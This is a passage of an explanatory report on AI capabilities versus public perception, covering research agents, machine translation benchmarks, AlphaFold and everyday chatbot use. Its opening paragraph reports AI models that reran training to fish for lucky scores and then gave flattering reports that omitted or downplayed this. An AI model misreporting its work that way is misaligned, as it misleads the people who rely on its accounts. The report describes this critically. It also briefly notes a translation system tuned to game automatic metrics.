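Their reports gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score, and both had recognised this in their working. Claude Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Epoch AI's researchers found these problems by going through the work themselves, but a reader without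 their training would have seen two competent accounts of a discovery.

The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without disclosing this, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty is in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

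This was a single task with a high target, a method that had worked well enough for people to publish. But another study had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers marked the agents' results and rejected both.

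AI does better when the goal is easy to measure and its human competitors have less time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in a language model, such as deception. Standard tests measured each fault, so the agents could keep adjusting a method until its score improved. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The human method in Epoch AI's trial very likely took much longer than eight hours to develop, which may explain part of the difference in results.

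All three studies concern research on AI, whereas progress in the laboratory sciences also depends on physical experiments. Theoretical physics often advances without them, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems about black holes during testing. The problems had no answer key to memorise, and only a few physicists can mark the solutions.

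## Translation: gradual improvement inside familiar products

Machine translation has been a free consumer product since AltaVista launched Babel Fish in 1997, so the public has used it for decades as it improved. In 2025, professional annotators rated the best system as good as or better than human translators in 10 of the 15 language pairs where they could compare the two. Translators noticed the improvement early because it affected their income. Most other users had little chance to notice it, and some evidence suggests that they trust translations too much.

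### From phrase tables to language models

The German sentence "Sie hat die Prüfung gestern nicht bestanden" means "She did not pass the exam yesterday". Until about 2016, the leading services would have translated it with a *phrase-based* system, which worked one sentence at a time, splitting it into short runs of words. The system looked up each run in a huge table of phrases and their translations, with probabilities calculated from documents that people had already translated. It then searched for the best-scoring combination and order, also using statistics on which words tend to follow one another in English. Sentences like this one caused trouble because "nicht bestanden" (not passed) comes at the end, far from the "hat" (has) that belongs with it.

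A *neural* system converts the whole sentence into lists of numbers before it writes anything. It then produces the translation one word or part of a word at a time, basing each choice on the entire German sentence and the English written so far. Google began switching Translate to this method in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Google reported that the neural system made about 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based system in a test on simple, isolated sentences.

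Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text in many languages, and only a small part of it is translated pairs. They can take a whole document, a screenshot and a set of instructions as input. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contest, has changed its rules to reflect this. WMT (2026) tests whether systems can keep to a formal tone, use a supplied glossary, leave the code in a web page intact and reproduce the spirit of a post that says "yuhuuuuuu".

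A language model can also revise and judge its own drafts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes several versions of each passage in sequence, using a prompt to refine the earlier ones. Language models then compare the versions two at a time, and the system submits the one with the most votes.

### How to score a translation

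BLEU, the oldest common measure of translation quality, compares a translation with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. It calculates what share of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the translation is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "She did not pass the exam yesterday", and one system writes "She did pass the exam yesterday". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference are 6/6, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.60, and the penalty for being one word short lowers the score to 51 out of 100. Another system writes "She has failed the exam yesterday". This has the right meaning, while the first translation has the opposite meaning, but it scores 0 because none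 of its four-word runs match. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which avoids such zeros but still rewards similar wording more than correct meaning.

Experts can do better by marking each error and recording its type and severity, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A common version deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Square brackets show where an expert might mark the two translations.

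| Translation | BLEU | Expert's marking | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did [ ] pass the exam yesterday. | 51 | Major accuracy error: "not" is missing | 5 |
| She [has failed] the exam yesterday. | 0 | Minor grammar error: wrong tense | 1 |

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it. A learned metric such as COMET takes the source, the translation and usually a reference, and predicts the score a person would give. More recently, researchers have asked a large language model to list the errors and give a mark. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, compares scores from these methods with people's scores from the 2026 contest. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the best language-model judges reached 0.83, while a version of COMET reached 0.74 and a version of BLEU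 0.73.

Developers can also train a system to score well on automatic metrics. In 2025, a Tencent system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, but did much worse when people rated its translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, note that its developers had used two automatic metrics as the training signal. For English to Icelandic, where the system ranked first automatically, people gave it 63 out of 100, compared with 88 for the human translation.

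People are inconsistent judges too. Zheng and colleagues had ten annotators with English degrees score 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation typically varied by about 16 points. When experts preferred one translation to another, the average annotator agreed only 55% of the time, and guessing would get about half right at most. Some of the pairs were probably very close in quality, but this is still a reason not to trust any single reader's verdict, even a bilingual reader's.

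### The dispute over "human parity"

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Microsoft meant that when bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time, there was no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and those of professional translators.

Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators, who saw some isolated sentences and some full articles. The researchers asked them which version conveyed the meaning better. On isolated sentences the translators chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On whole articles they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. They also thought the human version read better, both in isolated sentences and in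 whole articles.

Context makes such a difference because some mistakes don't show in a single sentence. Microsoft's system translated one app's name several different ways in the same article. Each version looked acceptable alone, but a reader of the whole article might have thought it was about several apps. Antonio Toral and colleagues also objected that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and so easier to translate back.

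Microsoft had met its own definition, but critics had shown that it was too easy. WMT has since adopted most of what they asked for. By 2025 its professional annotators judged passages in the context of whole documents, and all the source texts were originally written in the source language. The organisers also used a program to select the most difficult news articles, social media posts and speech recordings.

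### Machines and people at WMT 2025

On this harder test, machines did better against human translators than Microsoft's system had. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint best machine in 14 of the 16 language pairs scored by human judges. It matched or beat the human translation in ten of the 15 pairs that had one (English to Italian did not).

For most pairs, annotators marked minor and major errors and then gave an overall score from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the average scores.

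| Languages | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
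| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Several machines often beat the human translator in the same language pair. Eight did so from Czech to German, and ten from English to Chinese. Human translators ranked clearly first in five pairs: the four in the table and Japanese to Chinese. They tied with two machines for first place in English to Korean.

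The human translations were not the best that people can produce. Kocmi and colleagues say that professionals wrote them, but without the checking that a sworn legal translation or a published novel gets. A score of 70.5 for Russian suggests that the translator made a fair number of mistakes or that the annotators disliked the style. Untrained judges, at least, seem to penalise good translators for free wording, since *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd-workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference and favour literal machine ones.

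The marking was uneven. When several annotators scored the same English to Chinese passages, the correlation between their scores was only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A single annotator marked all the Czech to German translations. A specialist who reviewed the Serbian annotations found made-up words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. These faults are a good reason to distrust a lead of two or three points. But an average over hundreds of passages can be informative even when individual marks are poor, so the faults are unlikely to explain all of a 13-point lead in Russian.

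By 2025, the best systems had therefore probably caught up with ordinary professional translation in several major languages, though not with the most careful human work. Translation is one of the few fields in which experts, at least, were not badly surprised by AI's progress. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, the median estimate for when AI would translate about as well as an amateur fluent in both languages was 2024.

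Most of the winners were language models, not familiar translation services. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, writes that engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task, but this is true only of the best language models. From English to Serbian, an online service that the organisers did not name scored 90.6, slightly ahead of Claude 4 at 90.0.

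### A different comparison in 2026

WMT changed its method for 2026, so its results can't simply extend the 2025 comparison. Annotators now judge competing translations against each other. Many language pairs have no reference translation, and WMT (2026) explains that the existing references are machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. Comparing a system's translation with one of these references is therefore partly a comparison of two systems' output.

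One entrant in the evaluation task used an AI judge to rank the 2026 translations, including some by people. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that machine translations corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3, better than any unaided system. Translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. The corrected versions may have been more polished, but an AI judge may also prefer text that stays close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does. The rankings can't distinguish between these explanations.

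Zheng and colleagues also used AI judges to score current systems on most of the 2026 texts. One judge gave GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 about 89 out of 100 each, and gave Microsoft Translator, a service built only for translation, 67. A second judge gave the two chatbots about 81 and Microsoft Translator the same 67. Both judges scored the chatbots well above Microsoft Translator, though by different margins.

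### Rare languages, fiction, medicine and law

Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, has little text online for a system to learn from. Kocmi and colleagues call the 2025 translations into it largely unusable, and some systems instead wrote Swahili, an unrelated language. One of Gemini's ten results at or above human level is a narrow win over the human translator in Maasai, which means very little. Even the human translation's score of 9.6 is suspicious, since annotators hardly agreed with one another about Maasai.

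Systems similarly failed on Egyptian Arabic, which many millions of people speak, by tending to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. Gemini scored only 61, and Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3. A reader who doesn't know Arabic could miss the error, because the output is fluent and in the right alphabet.

Coverage has widened quickly since then. Zheng and colleagues tested 64 more languages with fewer resources, including Welsh, Swahili and Sundanese. Tencent's previous model scored 68 on translations between these languages and English, and its successor scored 93 about six months later. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95. AI judges again gave these scores, and they may be poor at judging the rarest languages. The test sentences have also been public since 2022, so training on them may have raised the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 by one method and 72 by the other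 on translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. Tencent did not test three of the contest's smallest languages, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi.

Fiction produced the highest scores in 2025. The best translation of a story into Japanese got 98 out of 100, but the English text was two chapters of amateur fiction from a fan website, and the organisers had too few stories to select difficult ones. Kocmi and colleagues add that annotators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but has lost the author's voice. A novel whose jokes no longer work could also score well, and puns and idioms were still weak points for the models of 2025.

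In medical translation, average accuracy matters less than the worst mistakes. Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate in 2019 on an emergency department's discharge instructions. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. In a 2021 study by Breena Taira and colleagues, advice to take ibuprofen for pain was translated into Armenian as advice to take an anti-tank missile.

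Newer systems very likely make fewer such errors, though they still make some. Zheng and colleagues examined 5,000 translations that Tencent's previous model had made of real-world material and found at least one inaccuracy in 56% of them. The new model cut the share with mistranslations by 43%, which would still leave errors in about a third of the translations. Most of those passages are probably good enough for reading a restaurant menu, but a person needs to check a translated dosage.

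Courts have had to consider whether a bad translation invalidates consent. In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The program produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?". The driver let the search go ahead, but a federal judge ruled in 2018 that he had not clearly consented and excluded the drugs police found from evidence.

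### Translators noticed first

In a 2025 study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared about 700 local job markets in the United States and found that the number of translators had grown more slowly where people had taken up Google Translate faster. They estimate that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the effect began while many people still didn't take machine translation seriously.

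Language models seem to have added to the pressure. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The survey was voluntary, and members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower. In 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant collected accounts from translators whose clients now sent them machine output to correct, at much lower rates than for translating.

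This work, called post-editing, is now normal enough that WMT encouraged it in 2026 even for its own human references. Some products may need no correction at all. Tencent worked on its new model with the makers of its mobile game *Honor of Kings*, and says that once a studio has connected the model to its software, translating a game takes no additional manual effort. Tencent is advertising its own tool, but translators' clients are hearing such claims.

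Unlike most users, translators know both languages and have a reason to read every sentence closely. Someone who corrects machine drafts all day can tell within a week whether the drafts have improved. Lower pay for translators is weaker evidence of quality, since a client may accept a worse translation because it costs almost nothing.

### Why other people didn't

Google replaced the whole method behind Translate in 2016 but kept the product's name, logo and two text boxes. It kept them again in late 2025, when it began using Gemini to improve the handling of idioms and slang. A new chatbot comes with a version number and a publicity campaign, so people know that something has changed. Much machine translation happens inside web browsers, shops and social media feeds, without a separate translation box.

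People who could judge the output sometimes noticed the improvement. The New York Times described how Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist in Tokyo, found one night in November 2016 that Google Translate had suddenly become far better. He used it to translate the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" from Japanese into English, and thought the result could almost have been the original. The day before, Google Translate had produced a barely grammatical version of the same passage.

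Users who know only one of the languages have no such test. They can see whether a translation is fluent, but fluency stopped being a good guide to accuracy once neural systems arrived. Errors in phrase-based systems often showed up as garbled English, whereas a mistranslation like "She did pass the exam yesterday" reads normally. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging answers to graduate-level science questions, and users of translation may also be unable to read the source text.

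Old jokes still shape the public's impression of machine translation. In the best known, a computer translates "the spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and returns "the vodka is good, but the meat is rotten". The story dates from the Cold War and probably never happened. People still remember it because vivid mistakes are generally easy to remember, but they don't retell routine successes such as a correctly translated hotel booking.

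Someone who laughs at that joke may still rely on the app without questioning it. Marianna Martindale and Marine Carpuat tested this in 2018 by showing people a mix of good and bad translations. Trust fell sharply after clumsy translations that had the meaning right, but much less after fluent ones that had it wrong. In a survey of 1,200 UK residents published in 2022, Lucas Nunes Vieira and colleagues found that users of machine translation were largely satisfied with it and mostly used it where a mistake would do little harm.

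Neither study compared people's estimates of accuracy with measured accuracy, so neither can show whether people underestimate or overestimate machine translation. Martindale and Carpuat's result does suggest that the direction of the error depends on the language. A user who trusts every fluent translation equally will probably be about right for English to Spanish but will expect far too much of Maasai translations.

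## Protein structure prediction: a result used by scientists and unseen by patients

Proteins carry out most of the processes in living cells, and what a protein can do depends largely on its three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has been able to predict most such shapes in minutes or hours, often about as accurately as an experiment, and the work won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hardly anyone outside biology has a reason to use AlphaFold, and any medicines it leads to will take years to reach patients.

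### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a *residue* and write the chain as a string of letters, which they can read cheaply from an organism's DNA. In the cell, the chain usually folds itself into the same shape every time. The chains of haemoglobin, for example, fold to form pockets that hold iron, which lets blood carry oxygen.

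The letters largely determine the shape, but calculating the shape from the letters is very hard. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Some researchers tried to simulate the forces between the atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that this takes too much computing even for moderately sized proteins, and that the physical models aren't accurate enough.

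The alternative to prediction is to do an experiment, such as growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays through it, or freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope. By 2021 experimenters had found the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of all residues in human proteins.

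### A blind test every two years

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to publish. The organisers release only the sequences, and teams send in their predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental results. As at the olympiad, nobody can have trained a model on the answers. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 groups sent in more than 128,000 predictions in 2024.

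The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible, finds the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct place, and averages the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.

Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a prediction puts 150 of them within 1 Å, 180 within 2 Å, 190 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å. The percentages are 75, 90, 95 and 100, so the score is their average, 90. Scientists generally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result, because experiments have errors too.

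The score usefully gives partial credit to flawed predictions. If a prediction gets both halves of a protein exactly right but bends the hinge between them the wrong way, the software can line up only one half at a time, so the prediction scores about 50. An average distance between predicted and real positions would make the same prediction look almost worthless.

### How fast the scores rose

Accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. In 2016, the best team's median score on the hardest category, proteins with no similar structure to copy from, was about 40. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and had a median score of just under 60 in that category. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* cites a specialist, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who called this an anomalous leap.

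In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, did far better, with a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and about 92 overall. Half of its predictions had a typical main-chain error below 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. It matched experimental accuracy on about 70 of nearly 100 proteins, according to The Decoder's *CASP15*. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem.

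Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now agree with experiment as closely as the experiments' own errors allow. Some are accurate enough to reveal minor mistakes in the experimental structures. The test has little room left to show improvement on ordinary single proteins, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 teams missed none of the target folds.

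DeepMind also put its predictions in a public online database, which now holds more than 200 million of them. That is about 2,000 times the number of different proteins whose structures experimenters had found by 2021, though many of the predictions are uncertain in places. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) reported that an open atlas made with another system, ESMFold2, went well beyond DeepMind's database.

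### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences, such as the same protein in other species, and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per residue. Columns that change together are a clue to the protein's shape. Suppose residues 12 and 60 touch. A mutation that makes residue 12 bulkier may spoil the fit unless residue 60 becomes smaller, so species with one change tend to have the other. Biologists had used this clue for years before AlphaFold.

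The system keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, which stores inferred information about their relative positions. For a protein of 300 residues, that is 90,000 entries. Each of the network's 48 blocks passes information between the two tables, so a better estimate of distances can change how the network processes the related sequences, and vice versa.

The entries in the second table have to be consistent with each other. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. A table that broke this rule would describe a shape that can't exist in three dimensions. The network therefore updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair.

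Another part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It gives each residue a position and an orientation, starting them all at the same point, then moves and rotates them step by step. It can temporarily break the chain so that one stretch can move without the rest. The whole network then runs three more times, each time starting from its previous result.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit their results. It then had the network predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions that seemed most reliable, and trained a fresh copy on both sets. AlphaFold therefore depended on decades of public laboratory work, and few other fields have a comparable archive.

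AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, estimating how well the distances around it will match an experiment. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found that residues with an estimated score of 90 had a true score of about 89 on average. Biologists who can't check a predicted shape can use these estimates to see which parts to distrust. Language models have been far worse at estimating their own reliability on graduate-level questions.

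### What remains unsolved

Predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, and many proteins work by joining with other molecules or changing shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to combinations of proteins with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The table shows results from CASP's 2024 round, in which most successful teams built on some version of AlphaFold.

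| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT_TS above 90, taking the best prediction for each |
| Several proteins joined together | Contacts between them scored about 0.8 out of 1, again taking the best prediction |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight |
| RNA | Almost all poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | An accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape in one case out of ten |
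| Small drug-like molecules attached to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions within roughly 1 Å |

The second row uses the best prediction for each target, so it looks better than any single team's results. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the joined proteins to high accuracy. Antibodies are especially difficult, probably because an antibody and its target haven't evolved together, so related sequences don't indicate where they touch. For RNA, the most likely problem is a shortage of known structures to learn from.

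Drug designers also need to know how strongly a molecule binds to its target. At CASP, the agreement between predicted and measured rankings of binding strength was 0.42, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ignoring ties, this means the predictions ranked about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order. Giving teams the real structures didn't improve their predictions, so more accurate structures alone won't solve this problem.

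Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold tends to give these low confidence, which is a useful warning but doesn't describe how they move. AlphaFold is also a poor guide to mutations. It relies on related sequences, which stay the same when one letter of a protein's sequence changes, so the predicted shape may hardly change even if the real protein unfolds. In sickle cell disease, a single changed residue leaves the shape of the haemoglobin chain almost intact but makes the molecules stick together, so a correct picture of one chain wouldn't reveal the illness.

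CASP (2026) chose the categories for its latest round to focus on such weaknesses. When asking laboratories for test cases, it told them that anything AlphaFold 3 could model well was probably too easy. The results came out just before a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the plateau of 2024 has ended.

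### Proteins and chatbots

AlphaFold is a specialised system that takes protein sequences and returns coordinates for their atoms. People don't encounter it when they chat with an assistant, so someone who judges AI entirely by chatbots has no direct evidence about it. AlphaFold's success is also weak evidence of how well a chatbot reasons.

In late 2026, general-purpose models began to do some of this work themselves. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the 2024 CASP proteins without letting them use other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't, which is roughly what a wrong shape gets. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a similar known structure, but scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 when there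 was nothing similar to find.

Those scores would still have been impressive in the early years of CASP. But Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models are largely remembering proteins from their training data. The low scores without databases suggest that memory helps little with these particular proteins, but they don't show that the models can work out a structure by reasoning. Another approach is to give a language model a specialised tool. *Calpha* (2026) describes a model that can answer in words or, when asked to fold a protein, call a structure-prediction module.

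General-purpose models look stronger at the related task of designing new proteins. Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein, so designers try to invent proteins that will stick to a chosen target. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models had succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of individual designs sticking. OpenAI had a lower success rate in November. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs based on GPT-6.2's shapes (10.9%) stuck to their targets, according to iFeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, reached 19% in its original paper. These were separate experiments, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

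### From a shape to a medicine

Knowing a protein's shape helps near the start of drug development. Researchers still have to establish that acting on the protein would help patients. If it wouldn't, the drug will fail however accurate the structure is. They also have to find a molecule that acts on the protein and make sure it reaches the right tissue without doing serious harm. The drug then goes through clinical trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for the first signs of benefit, and Phase III tests the drug on many more patients.

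Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is one of the clearest tests of AI in this process. AI helped choose the target, and generative AI helped design the molecule. In a Phase II trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the most successful of three dosing schedules gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while the placebo group lost 20. Only 18 patients were on that schedule, and chance often inflates the best result among three small groups, so a larger trial may well find a smaller benefit.

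In a 2024 review of drugs from AI-focused companies, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% had succeeded in Phase I, which is better than usual. In Phase II the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average, though very few drugs had got that far. AI may therefore have been better at finding safe molecules with drug-like properties than at finding effective ones. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug for which AI had both chosen the target and designed the molecule.

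It isn't always clear which drugs count as AI-discovered. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Scientists had discovered it using physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug that is nearly ready for patients depends on how broad the definition is.

LEAP's panelists faced the same problem of definition when they forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. For 2040, the public's median was 15%, the experts' 25% and the superforecasters' 45%. The superforecasters as a group gave a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 70%. For 2030, the experts' median was 5%, and the other two groups gave similar answers.

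Panelists with low forecasts told LEAP that approval takes more than ten years and that much of the drug industry is slow to change its methods. Those with high forecasts expected AI to become a standard tool by 2040. Some pointed out that a few very successful drugs can account for a large share of sales, so one AI-discovered blockbuster could raise the figure sharply. But if development keeps taking about ten years, most of the drugs that count in 2040 will be ones researchers start on by about 2030. People who doubt that AI will be routine in drug discovery by about 2030 therefore have a good reason to give a low forecast.

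These forecasts can't show that the public underestimates AlphaFold, because they concern an effect that comes long after structure prediction. A person could know exactly how accurate AlphaFold is and still answer 15%, because trials are slow and often fail. If the superforecasters turn out to be right, both the experts and the public will have been too cautious.

### How many people have heard of AlphaFold?

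Nobody seems to have published a poll that asks laypeople how accurately AI can predict a protein's shape, or one that compares public awareness of the field before and after the Nobel Prize. Public expectations could plausibly lag behind progress here, but nobody has measured whether they do.

Specialists recognised the achievement years before the Nobel Prize. Moult gave his verdict in 2020, and *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) marked AlphaFold's Lasker Award, a leading prize in medical research. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Nobel committee said then that more than two million people had used AlphaFold 2. That is a huge number for a molecular biology tool, but only about one person in 4,000 worldwide. The prize must have introduced AlphaFold to many others, though people who read a headline may not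 have learned what it predicts or how well.

The largest gains in single-protein accuracy came four years before the prize brought this attention. In August 2026, Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reported that the company had dissolved the group but kept the database and prediction server online. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic.

Patients are unlikely to notice AlphaFold even when they benefit from it. Researchers have used its predictions in work towards a malaria vaccine, but a person who receives a vaccine cannot tell whether its designers spent two years finding a protein's structure or looked it up in an afternoon. Anyone can view a protein in AlphaFold's database, but most people could not tell whether the predicted structure was right.

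People who have heard only that AI "solved protein folding" may make the opposite mistake and expect new cures soon. LEAP's drug question gives a faint hint of this, since the public's median forecast was slightly higher than the experts' for 2027, though much lower for 2040.

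## What people see: everyday use, weaker models and memorable errors

Many people judge AI by what a chatbot does for them. OpenAI counts about a billion weekly ChatGPT users, while few people will ever open AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures. Using a chatbot is a poor guide to how well AI does hard mathematics or long programming jobs, because people rarely ask for such things, and those who did in 2025 often got an answer from a model much weaker than the best. People also tend to draw the same conclusions from a chatbot's mistakes as they would from a person's. It is less certain that any of this makes public expectations lag behind AI's progress, because people may just be judging how useful AI is to them.

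### What people ask for

In September 2025, OpenAI and a group of academic economists published a study of how people used ChatGPT from May 2024 to July 2025. It drew on more than 1.5 million messages, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. An AI model sorted messages into 24 topics, and the researchers checked its sorting against human judgments. David Deming, one of the economists, reports in the newsletter forklightning that practical advice accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and looking for information for 21.3%. Computer programming made up only 4.2%, much less than he had expected.

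Hard mathematics and science have no category of their own. The nearest is technical help, under which eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) lists mathematical calculation, data analysis and programming. That category fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. Tutoring made up another 10.2% and must include plenty of school mathematics, but a model can explain fractions without being close to olympiad standard.

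People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so the 4.2% about programming came to roughly 100 million a day. Many programmers also use other products. Programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving to Codex, the company's coding agent, which these figures leave out. The people who see AI's best programming therefore increasingly see it outside ordinary chats.

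The pattern had changed little by the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that advice, writing and information were still the most common uses, while making and analysing images and other media was growing fastest and made up 7.8% of messages. Individual users double the number of different tasks they have tried within six months of signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). But trying more everyday tasks, such as cover letters or holiday pictures, doesn't show them whether the model can prove a theorem.

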